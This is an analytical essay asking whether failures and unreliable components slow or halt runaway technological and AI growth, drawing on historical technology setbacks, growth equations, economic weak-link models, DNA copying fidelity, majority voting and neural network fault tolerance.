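A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings. If the newer machines had been idle half the time and the older ones had never stopped, the real gain would still have been 5,600-fold, only one doubling less. The gain would disappear only if the newer machines worked less than one hour in 10,000. Poor reliability therefore cannot have cancelled the growth in raw computing, but it might still greatly reduce what people get from that computing, which was Ray's point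 when he separated power from performance.

### Fields that recovered

The history of technology offers some tests of whether fields survive the failure of their products, though most of the best-known cases fall outside Kurzweil's main claim. He claims exponential growth specifically for the processing and movement of information. In his reply to Lanier, he described transport as being at the top of an S-curve, mainly because telephones, video meetings and other communication had met many of the needs that once required travel. Aircraft and power stations therefore cannot refute his claim of exponential growth, but they can show how a dramatic failure affects a field.

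The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35 people, and in April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. BOAC grounded the fleet. Investigators at Farnborough put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. The fuselage burst from metal fatigue that began at the corner of a window, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, far fewer than the designers had expected.

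A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. Three weeks later Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic. Boeing built 865 707s, while de Havilland built only 114 Comets of all versions. De Havilland took the early risk and lost its lead, and its rivals learned from the investigation. This fits Kurzweil's distinction between a field and its products well. But airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the 707 did, so a field can recover from its failures without growing exponentially afterwards.

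Microprocessors are a fairer test of his claim because they belong to information technology. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, traced wrong results in his calculations to Intel's new Pentium chip. The chip used a table of 1,066 entries to work out the digits of a quotient, and five were missing, though most divisions never used them. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed one. In December, after IBM had stopped selling computers with the chip, Intel offered a replacement to everyone and set aside $475 million to pay for it.

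Kurzweil wrote that the problems with Intel's chips were extremely subtle, were quickly fixed and caused "almost no repercussions". He is right about the first two points, but the third is hard to square with a recall that cost Intel about 4 per cent of its revenue for the year. Still, the recall barely affected the field. The fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in March 1994 and 200 megahertz in June 1996, so speed doubled in little more than two years despite the recall during that period.

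Spaceflight recovered much more slowly. NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986 and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It lost *Columbia* and its crew of seven in February 2003 and waited 29 months to fly again. NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, and no American spacecraft carried people into orbit for almost nine years after that.

The recovery came from a different product, SpaceX's Falcon 9. SpaceX lost one of these rockets in flight in June 2015 and flew again within six months. It lost another on the launch pad in September 2016 and flew again after four and a half months. When an upper stage failed in July 2024, the rocket was back in service in about two weeks. None of these rockets was carrying people, which makes a quick return easier. Even so, the time lost to a failure fell from years with NASA's shuttle to about two weeks. Attempts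 to reach orbit worldwide rose from 55 in 2005 to more than 220 in 2023, so a critic who looked only at the shuttle would have wrongly concluded that the field was in decline.

### Fields that stalled

The *Hindenburg* caught fire at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people, and no large airship carried paying passengers across an ocean again. The fire was the last in a series of airship disasters. Britain had given up its programme after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48, and the US Navy lost 73 men when the *Akron* crashed in 1933.

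Everyone knew that filling airships with helium instead of hydrogen would prevent another fire like the one at Lakehurst, because helium does not burn. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and in 1938 refused to sell it to Nazi Germany. Helium would not have made airships faster or better at surviving storms, one of which had destroyed the *Akron*. The *Hindenburg* took two to three days to cross the Atlantic, while the flying boats that Pan American began using for passengers in the summer of 1939 took little more than a day. Even without any fire, aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships, though several years later than they did.

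The case also shows a problem with talking about "fields" at all. A run of disasters helped to end passenger airships, but if the field is air travel, the airship was an early S-curve and the aeroplane was the next one. Anyone who draws the boundary after the event can find some larger field that kept going, so no failure could ever count against the reply. To test it, one has to name the field and the measure beforehand. Kurzweil, to his credit, does this for computing per dollar, but success there tells us little about other fields. When a review of *The Singularity Is Near* on the forum LessWrong accused Kurzweil of leaving out technologies that break his law, one reader asked for three examples, and a commenter named transport, where rapid progress had given way to decades of stagnation.

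American nuclear power is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's reply, because no plainly better technology replaced it. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve the construction of another new reactor until February 2012.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was only part of the reason nuclear construction declined in the United States. Orders for reactors had peaked in 1973, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected after the oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates had risen. The accident caused further delays and raised costs at other plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new licences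 and required changes at plants across the country.

The existing reactors became far more reliable. They produced a little under 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 per cent by the early 2000s. As reliability improved and plants already under construction were completed, total output tripled between 1980 and 2000. So engineers largely fixed the glitches, but the field still stopped building new reactors. The technology itself was still viable, since France connected about forty reactors to its grid in the 1980s, nearly all of them the same broad type as the one at Three Mile Island.

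### Why some fields came back

Severity does not explain the difference, since the two Comet crashes of 1954 killed 56 people and Three Mile Island killed none. Nor does knowing the cause, because engineers understood what had gone wrong with the reactor and knew how to make an airship that would not burn.

Whether customers had a substitute explains more. Nothing else could carry passengers as fast as a jet, and nobody wanted to go back to pre-Pentium chips, so customers waited for a version that worked. Airship passengers could take a faster aeroplane, and American utilities could burn coal or build less. The airship and nuclear industries were already losing customers when their failures happened.

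A field also gets more chances to learn from failure before its money runs out when each attempt is cheap and quick. Intel could correct a table and produce new chips within months. SpaceX could build another rocket in the time it took to find the fault in the last one. But a utility that ordered a reactor in the 1970s could expect to wait about ten years for it and pay interest the whole time.

Finally, it mattered whether one failure stopped everybody. The Comet's grounding did not prevent Boeing from developing the 707, and Intel's competitors went on selling chips. But after Three Mile Island, the whole American nuclear industry had to wait. Regulators had good reasons to treat similar reactors alike, but this made otherwise largely unrelated projects more likely to stall together. These few famous cases are not a random sample, and the Shuttle fits the pattern only loosely. Its attempts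 were expensive and slow, and the field survived because other people were free to build other rockets.

### If an AI company shelved a model

Suppose an AI company cancels a new model shortly before release because it fails safety tests, then releases a better one some weeks later. This case would resemble the Pentium much more than nuclear power. Customers would have no better substitute than another company's advanced AI, the next attempt would take only weeks, and one company's decision would not bind the others. The failure would delay the company but slow the field very little, as Kurzweil's reply implies.

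However, the companies' independence could end quickly. If every laboratory had to adopt stricter tests after such a failure, the whole field would be delayed. If an accident were serious enough for governments to halt all the leading laboratories together, AI would be in the position of American nuclear power in 1979, no matter what its engineers had learned about the cause.

Kurzweil's reply also protects Good's intelligence explosion less than it protects Kurzweil's own trend. Many companies contribute to an industry-wide trend, but Good's loop could run inside a single company, with thousands of copies of one AI system doing the research. Those copies share the same faults. If the correlation between them is close to 1, the formula for the variance of an average gives about *s*² whether there is one copy or a million.

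## The middle view that failures slow growth without stopping it

Many people who take failures seriously expect them to delay rapid progress, not prevent it. Bach told a reader that he hoped reliability problems would act as a brake. He said people would patiently solve or work around the problems, and so have time to adjust. He thought this would make a good beta test, a trial in which outsiders use a product before its release.

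Bach was expressing a hope, and he gave no reason why the problems would be bad enough to slow progress but not to stop it. Other writers have been more specific about what would slow progress.

### Trying out a thousand ideas

William Hertling, a novelist who writes about AI, doubts that an AI could improve itself within days or weeks, partly because it would have to find out which changes work. He imagines the first human-level AI running on 10,000 computers and considering 1,000 possible improvements. Each would need ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else had got worse. Testing them one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, and such a large system would leave few spare computers for testing several at once.

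The checks take only a sixth of this time. Most of the delay comes from training versions that may be no better, because the AI cannot tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. If it could reject nine ideas in ten without trying them, the round would take 50 days.

Hertling expects the delay to shrink as hardware improves. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years. Then 10,000 of the newer computers could try 100 ideas at once and finish the round in five days. But this assumes the AI stays the same size. Developers have so far used cheaper computing to build larger systems, and a system that grew 100-fold in that time would still need 1.4 years for each round.

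### People and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They consider this only the start of the analysis, because people can also change the trials, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

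Past failures give organisations one reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has been through this has good reason to test the next tool for longer, even if that tool is better.

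This constraint mainly slows the use of AI, so it could slow Good's loop less. An AI company doesn't need a clinical trial to improve its own research systems. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow change in society than slow progress in AI. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the loop because, they argue, AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and research includes plenty of both.

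### How strong the brake has to be

A simple hypothetical model can show what kind of failure would slow growth without stopping it. Suppose AI capability grows exponentially at a rate *g*, and failures waste a constant share *w* of the effort that produces the growth. If progress is proportional to the remaining effort, the growth rate falls to (1 − *w*)*g* and the doubling time becomes 1/(1 − *w*) times as long.

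A doubling time of twelve months therefore becomes sixteen months if failures waste a quarter of the effort, two years if they waste half, and ten years if they waste nine tenths. Growth remains exponential in each case. Kurzweil's figures show the doubling time lengthening from about twelve months to sixteen, but they contain no evidence that failures were the cause.

Losses that rise with capability can do more damage. A slightly longer equation includes them:

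d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^(1 + *r* − *b*)

Here *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, and *b* measures how fast losses from failures rise. Each time capability doubles, better AI multiplies the growth rate by 2^*r* and the extra losses divide it by 2^*b*. If *r* is larger than *b*, growth accelerates and *A* becomes infinite in finite time. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If *b* is larger, growth is slower than exponential.

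In the table, *A* starts at 1, *g* is 0.5 a year and *r* is 1.

| Year | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | | 148 | 12 |
| 20 | | about 22,000 | 36 |

With no rising losses at all, *A* would become infinite after two years, so a *b* of 0.5 only postpones this by two years. Yet these losses are not small. By the time *A* reaches 100, failures are wiping out nine tenths of the progress that would otherwise occur, and growth still runs away. A critic therefore has to show more than that failures waste most of the effort. They have to waste it at a rate that rises faster than the benefit of better AI. (Nothing real becomes infinite, of course. Long before then, something the equation omits, such as a shortage of chips or energy, would take over.)

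Even with the largest *b* in the table, growth continues, and capability reaches 100 in year 36. Growth would stop completely only if losses absorbed all the effort, as repairs eventually do in the model of Lanier's planet of helpdesks.

Whether an obstacle appears to slow growth or stop it can also depend on how much time the model allows. The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing a mind may become harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes this argument and objects that it assumes fixed resources. If the AI can instead work for as long as it needs, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before. Intelligence then keeps growing, but only linearly,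 which is very slow by the standards of the singularity.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Some parts of development may take the same time no matter how capable the researcher is. If 30 per cent of a development cycle cannot be sped up, the whole cycle can become at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). For example, if a cycle has 70 days of design and programming and 30 days of testing that cannot be shortened, making design and programming ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 100 days to 37. Making them 100 times as fast cuts it only to about 31.

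That limit still allows a great deal of progress. If every cycle makes the AI 10 per cent better, its capability grows by about 42 per cent a year with 100-day cycles and more than triples each year with 30-day cycles. The limit applies only to the length of a cycle, so growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last. A minimum cycle length does rule out reaching infinite capability in a finite time, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period.

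Training a new model is probably the most important fixed step at present, and it can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). With only four training rounds a year, each round would have to multiply capability by almost six to produce a thousandfold gain in one year. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to train more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

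Testing does not have to keep taking 30 days, either. AI systems could write and run tests faster than people do, but better systems might need longer tests because their remaining faults are rarer and harder to find.

### One bad step and one slow step

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* began with the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of production after the seal. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal study of "weak links" in economics to this model. In it, a product requires many tasks, and its expected value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. If one task has a quality of zero, the product is worthless, however well people do the rest.

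Small errors compound in long processes. If workers do each task 99 per cent well, a product with ten tasks keeps 90 per cent of its potential value, but one with 100 tasks keeps only 37 per cent. Raising quality to 99.9 per cent brings the longer process back to 90 per cent. So ten times as many steps cause no extra loss if the error in each step falls to a tenth. The glitch objection therefore depends on its fourth premise, that errors fall more slowly than the number of steps grows.

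In this model, a company with a million excellent ideas for improving its AI gains little from them if its tests are poor.

A weak link can also be a task that people do well but slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the Stanford economist Charles Jones's point that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. One explanation is that the computer speeds up only some of the owner's tasks.

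Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much this matters. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily plentiful tasks can stand in for scarce ones. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With a *σ* of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Doing the same for a third of the economy, roughly half of all the work people are paid for, would raise output by less than a fifth if *σ* is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer. It would raise output by half if *σ* is 0.5, and more than triple it if *σ* is 0.75, so a lot depends on a number that is hard to measure.

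Over time, machines also take on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks while their existing machines kept improving. In their model of the future, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

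Their appendix approximates the faster case with the growth equation above, written in different symbols. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year and *r* − *b* equals 1.06, so growth should become infinite after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23, years. In the full simulation this takes almost 40 years from 2020, because the last weak links hold growth back until machines take them over.

If people must always do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But in the slower case, this future looks the same as the explosive one for the next 75 years. Early growth figures might therefore not show whether an obstacle is delaying explosive growth or preventing it.

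The inputs are rough, because the two economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and chose the 0.5 per cent figure partly by introspection. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than the economists assume. In a competing model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

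A weak link can slow growth even when nothing malfunctions, but unreliable machines can keep weak links in place. If a machine gets a task right 95 times in 100 and nobody knows which five results are wrong, a person may have to check all 100. The work then goes only as fast as the person can check it, even if the machine works instantly. Making the machine reliable enough to run unchecked could speed up the work more than making the machine faster.

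### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader case against the singularity, most of which would apply even to machines that never failed. He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A period of fast growth is not enough evidence, because fast growth often levels off. When a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population, the result reached infinity in 2026.

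He gives several reasons to expect AI to level off too. One is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Another reason is bottlenecks, since even one slow part limits how much a whole process can speed up. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

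Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is close to Vinge's logarithmic law and provides some of the data Vinge lacked. But the result depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

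The best reply to Thorstad accepts that ideas become harder to find and focuses on how fast the number of researchers grows. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, increasing around three-million-fold, while the research effort behind them rose only eighteenfold. Better chips did not create more chip engineers, but if the chips had done the research themselves, and research effort had grown in proportion to their power, it would have risen millions of times. Thorstad would answer that more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence. He doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although their transistor counts rose by that much. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra research a better AI can do.

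In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad. They defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support, and they also offer evidence for the strong version. A commenter objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to hire less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of one researcher would be a "groupthink factory" because they would all share the same blind spots.

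More recent figures also support the reply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the ratio *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how much extra research effort raises progress and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

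These estimates give a rough idea of how bad failures would have to be to prevent a runaway. If research effort rises in proportion to *A*, the *r* in the growth equation equals *λ* − *β*. If *β* is 1, a ratio of 1.2 gives an *r* of 0.2, and failures would have to take away another 13 per cent of progress with every doubling of capability. With a ratio of 1.9, they would have to take away another 46 per cent each time. The first figure is plausible, but the second would require reliability to deteriorate very quickly.

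Other bottlenecks could mean that a smaller loss is enough. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth depends on the weaker of two forces: how fast effective computing power increases and how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Thorstad's obstacles and the glitch objection therefore reinforce each other, because a smaller loss from failures is enough when ideas are harder to find.

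### What has to be measured

Estimating *r* requires data from inside AI companies, some of which now measure how much AI speeds up their research. Chan and colleagues want to know how these companies divide their spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. It would also help to measure how much of a development cycle nobody can shorten, and what share of tasks people keep because machines are too unreliable to do them alone.

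*b* describes how losses change as capability rises, so a single failure rate, however high, is not enough to estimate it. An estimate requires the share of work lost in at least two generations of machines and the difference in their capability. Operators of large computers have measured such losses. If capability rises tenfold and the share of work that survives failures falls from 90 per cent to 80 per cent, losses double, but *b* is only about 0.05. That would prevent a runaway only if *r* were already close to zero.

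## Whether living things show that unreliable parts are no obstacle

Living things have run on unreliable parts for more than three billion years, so they are a natural test of whether repair can keep up with growing complexity. Both sides of the dispute cite them. In his reply about failure rates, Kurzweil says imperfection is inherent in any complex process, including human intelligence. Bach cautions those who hope to evolve an artificial mind that evolution is buggy, takes a long time and produces narrow intelligences.

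### Good enough, and buggy

Kurzweil writes that human intelligence only had to be good enough to outwit our competitors, and he doesn't claim that the brain is well made. But the brain keeps working as it loses neurons, which he attributes to its dense connections. Information can take many routes from one point to another, as on the Internet, and the brain spreads what it learns over many connections, so no single cell is essential.

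Human imperfection shows that an imperfect system can work, but this does not by itself answer the glitch objection, because the critics doubt that such a system can keep becoming more complex. Kurzweil's argument about self-organising methods addresses that doubt more directly. With these methods, a programmer writes a learning procedure that adjusts the system until it performs well. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil said that this can add complexity without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic.

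Kurzweil's model is the human genome, which by his count holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million once repetition is removed. Compressed, it is smaller than Microsoft Word, while a mature brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes. The genome can be so short because it describes patterns that the growing body repeats with random variation, and experience supplies the rest of the information. For example, a few genes describe the four cell types of the cerebellum, and the body repeats that pattern several billion times. He concludes that nobody will have to write the billions of lines of code that worried Ray.

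Bach partly accepted this argument. He thought the only way to get an interesting artificial intelligence was to let it organise itself in a network of neuron-like parts. But he expected growing it to be a delicate and buggy process, like developing complex software. A reader suggested that machine minds could evolve far faster than human ones because they would not need 15 years to grow a body. Bach answered that complex things tend to fall apart unless a great deal of energy goes into supporting them.

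### Copying DNA

Biologists have measured how often cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. DNA consists of two strands, each a sequence of four kinds of chemical base. The bases pair across the strands in a fixed way, so each strand determines the other. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands and builds a new partner for each. If the cell relied only on the attraction between matching bases, it would get about one base in 100 wrong, according to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*.

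An enzyme called a polymerase does much better. It makes one error in every 10,000 to 100,000 bases, and it holds each new pair in a pocket that fits only a correct one (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, *Fidelity of DNA replication*, 2018). A wrong base fits badly and slows the copying. The end of the new strand can then move to a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the wrong base. This proofreading reduces errors by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

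In mismatch repair, other proteins then search the new DNA for mismatched pairs. They need some way to tell which strand is new, because comparing only two strands shows that there is an error but not which one contains it.

A human cell has 6.4 billion base pairs, so it copies 12.8 billion bases before it divides. The table starts from the one-in-100 figure and then uses the rates in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*.

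| Stage | Error rate per base | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Base pairing alone | 1 in 100 | 128 million |
| With the polymerase's selection | 1 in 100,000 | about 128,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | about 1,280 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

None of these stages is close to perfect. Proofreading misses about one error in 100, and mismatch repair misses about one in 1,000. The final copy is accurate because each stage catches most of what the previous one missed. DNA repair is a good answer to Bach's claim that a debugger has to be more masterful than the program it debugs, because repair proteins are far simpler than the cells they maintain, and their own genes lie in the DNA they repair.

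Bach was right about energy, however. According to *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, correcting each error takes more energy as copying becomes more accurate.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be. Suppose that a genome has *L* bases and that each has a chance *u* of coming out wrong. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to *e*^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. If the best version of the genome leaves *s* times as many copies as its mutants do, it can hold its own only if *s* × *e*^(−*uL*) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

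*uL* < ln *s*

Beyond this limit, errors destroy the best version faster than natural selection can restore it.

If the best version leaves ten times as many copies, for example, ln *s* is about 2.3. With one error in 100 bases, the genome can then be at most about 230 bases long. The polymerase's selection raises the limit to 230,000, proofreading to 23 million and mismatch repair to 23 billion. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion bases, so it would be within the limit only with all three. A larger advantage helps little, since raising *s* from 10 to 100 only doubles each limit.

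The threshold makes the glitch objection precise. A genome ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate, as in Kremer's O-ring model, and if accuracy doesn't keep up, the genome has to stop growing. Most RNA viruses copy their genomes without proofreading, and those genomes are typically around 10,000 bases long, while coronaviruses, which do proofread, have genomes of up to about 30,000.

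Among microbes with DNA, copying accuracy has risen as fast as genome length over a much wider range. The geneticist John Drake found in 1991 that these microbes make about 0.003 errors each time they copy their whole genome, although the longest genome he examined was several thousand times the length of the shortest. The error rate per base was therefore almost exactly inversely proportional to genome length. This makes the fourth premise of the glitch argument, that no means of coping improves as fast as complexity, false as a general law.

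The formula is cruder for animals, because it treats every error as harmful and ignores sexual reproduction. A human child has roughly 60 to 70 new mutations, which built up over many cell divisions in the parents. Most fall in stretches of DNA where they make little difference. If all were harmful, our species would be far beyond the threshold. Sexual reproduction also helps a population get rid of several harmful mutations at a time.

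Eigen's limit also makes it harder to explain how life began. A genome of 230 bases is much too short to contain the gene for a proofreading polymerase, which is thousands of bases long. Early life thus needed accurate copying to preserve the genes that make copying accurate, and biologists still debate how it overcame this problem. This is a real counterpart to Bach's endless series of debuggers. A machine that starts out making too many errors might never improve its own error correction, even if a slightly better machine could go on improving indefinitely.

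### Replacing cells and fighting infection

Bodies also cope by discarding and replacing parts. An adult replaces roughly 300 billion cells a day, most of them blood cells. A red blood cell lasts about four months, and a cell in the lining of the gut only a few days. When a cell's DNA is badly damaged, the cell usually stops dividing or kills itself. Cells also discard faulty proteins. Kurzweil reports that up to a third of newly made protein molecules fold into the wrong shape, and that cells tag these and break them down for reuse.

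This upkeep takes a lot of energy. Making protein, much of it to replace old protein, takes around a fifth of the energy a resting person uses. But in a healthy adult that share stays fairly steady, as does the share of work that goes to repairs in the model where the workforce's capacity grows as fast as its repair work.

The immune system copes with faults that nobody could list beforehand. The body produces billions of white blood cells with randomly assembled receptors, removes most of those that would attack its own tissues, and multiplies any that match an invader. This is self-organisation in Kurzweil's sense, and it works against germs that no ancestor met. But it takes a week or two to reach full strength against a new infection, and its mistakes cause autoimmune disease. Immune genes vary a great deal from person to person, so a germ that kills one person may not kill another. Without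 that variety, a single infection could cause a correlated failure across the whole population.

The brain replaces few of its neurons and relies more on spare capacity, which varies greatly from one part of the brain to another. Parkinson's disease usually causes obvious symptoms only after about half of a particular group of cells has died. But nearly all the brain's commands to the body pass through the brainstem, and a small stroke there can leave a person able to move only their eyes.

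### Cancer and ageing

Repair can itself break down. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk note that faults in mismatch repair have a well-known link with cancer, and that researchers have more recently linked some cancers to faulty proofreading. Based on the figures in the table, a cell without mismatch repair makes about 1,000 times as many errors at each division. Each extra error could disable another safeguard, which would lead to still more errors. Natural selection then works against the body, because the mutant cells that divide fastest leave the most descendants.

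However, animals with more cells do not necessarily get proportionally more cancer. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person. If each cell carried the same risk, few elephants would reach old age, yet cancer kills a smaller share of elephants than of people. Part of the reason may be that elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Larger species may get somewhat more cancer than smaller ones, but the increase is far smaller than the difference in cell numbers.

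Ageing is a clearer example of living things failing to cope with unreliable parts. Kurzweil describes how old cells produce less of the energy they need to clear away misfolded proteins, which then clump together and may contribute to Alzheimer's disease. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, so it is about 32 times as high at 80 as at 40. A common explanation is that energy spent on repair cannot go into reproduction. An animal that accidents or predators will probably kill much sooner would gain little from maintaining its body for centuries.

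Species survive because each generation starts again from a single cell, much as a restart would have reset the Patriot battery's clock. This fits Kurzweil's distinction between a field and its products. But a single complex machine meant to run for a very long time is more like a body, which wears out.

### Three copies and a vote

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that engineers could get reliable results from unreliable parts without copying any biological detail. His paper, published in 1956, grew out of lectures that compared automata with living organisms. In its simplest form, the method runs three copies of a component that answers yes or no and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability *e*, the vote is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or when all three are, which has probability *e*³. Together these come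 to

3*e*² − 2*e*³

An error rate of 1 per cent therefore drops to about 0.03 per cent. Three such groups can vote again, which takes nine copies, and three groups of nine can vote once more. The table shows the results when every error is independent and when a tenth of each copy's errors come from a cause that affects all the copies at once.

| Copies | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
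|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 800 |
| 9 | about 1 in 3.8 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 27 | about 1 in 4.7 trillion | about 1 in 1,000 |

The middle column contradicts Bach's prediction that the resources needed to overcome complexity would approach infinity. Using 27 times as much hardware makes the result about 47 billion times as reliable. The last column shows that this gain depends heavily on errors being independent. Voting cannot remove shared errors, which soon account for nearly all the errors that remain.

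Voting also helps only if each copy is right more than half the time. With three copies, an error rate of 60 per cent rises to 65. The component that counts the votes has to work too. If it errs once in 1,000 times, three copies with a 1 per cent error rate give a wrong result about 0.13 per cent of the time, and most of those errors come from the counter. Von Neumann dealt with this by replacing each signal with a large bundle of signals and repeatedly restoring the majority within the bundle, using parts that could themselves fail. He found that this works if each part fails less than about 1 per cent of the time, but it could take thousands of copies of every part.

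### Damaging a neural network

Neural networks are the best test of Kurzweil's claim about self-organisation, because they are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. A network's learned knowledge is stored as numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers can delete or corrupt weights and see how well the network still works.

Neural networks tolerate some kinds of damage very well, whereas few ordinary programs would run with a third of their code missing. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed the smallest 30 to 50 per cent of a language model's weights without retraining it. Performance collapsed quickly only when they removed more than that.

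A chip can also corrupt a weight by flipping one of its bits from 0 to 1 or back. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, introduced a single random flip into each run of three language models on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Flips in the early and middle layers did less harm because later layers partly corrected them. Flips in the last three or four layers did more harm because too few layers followed to correct them.

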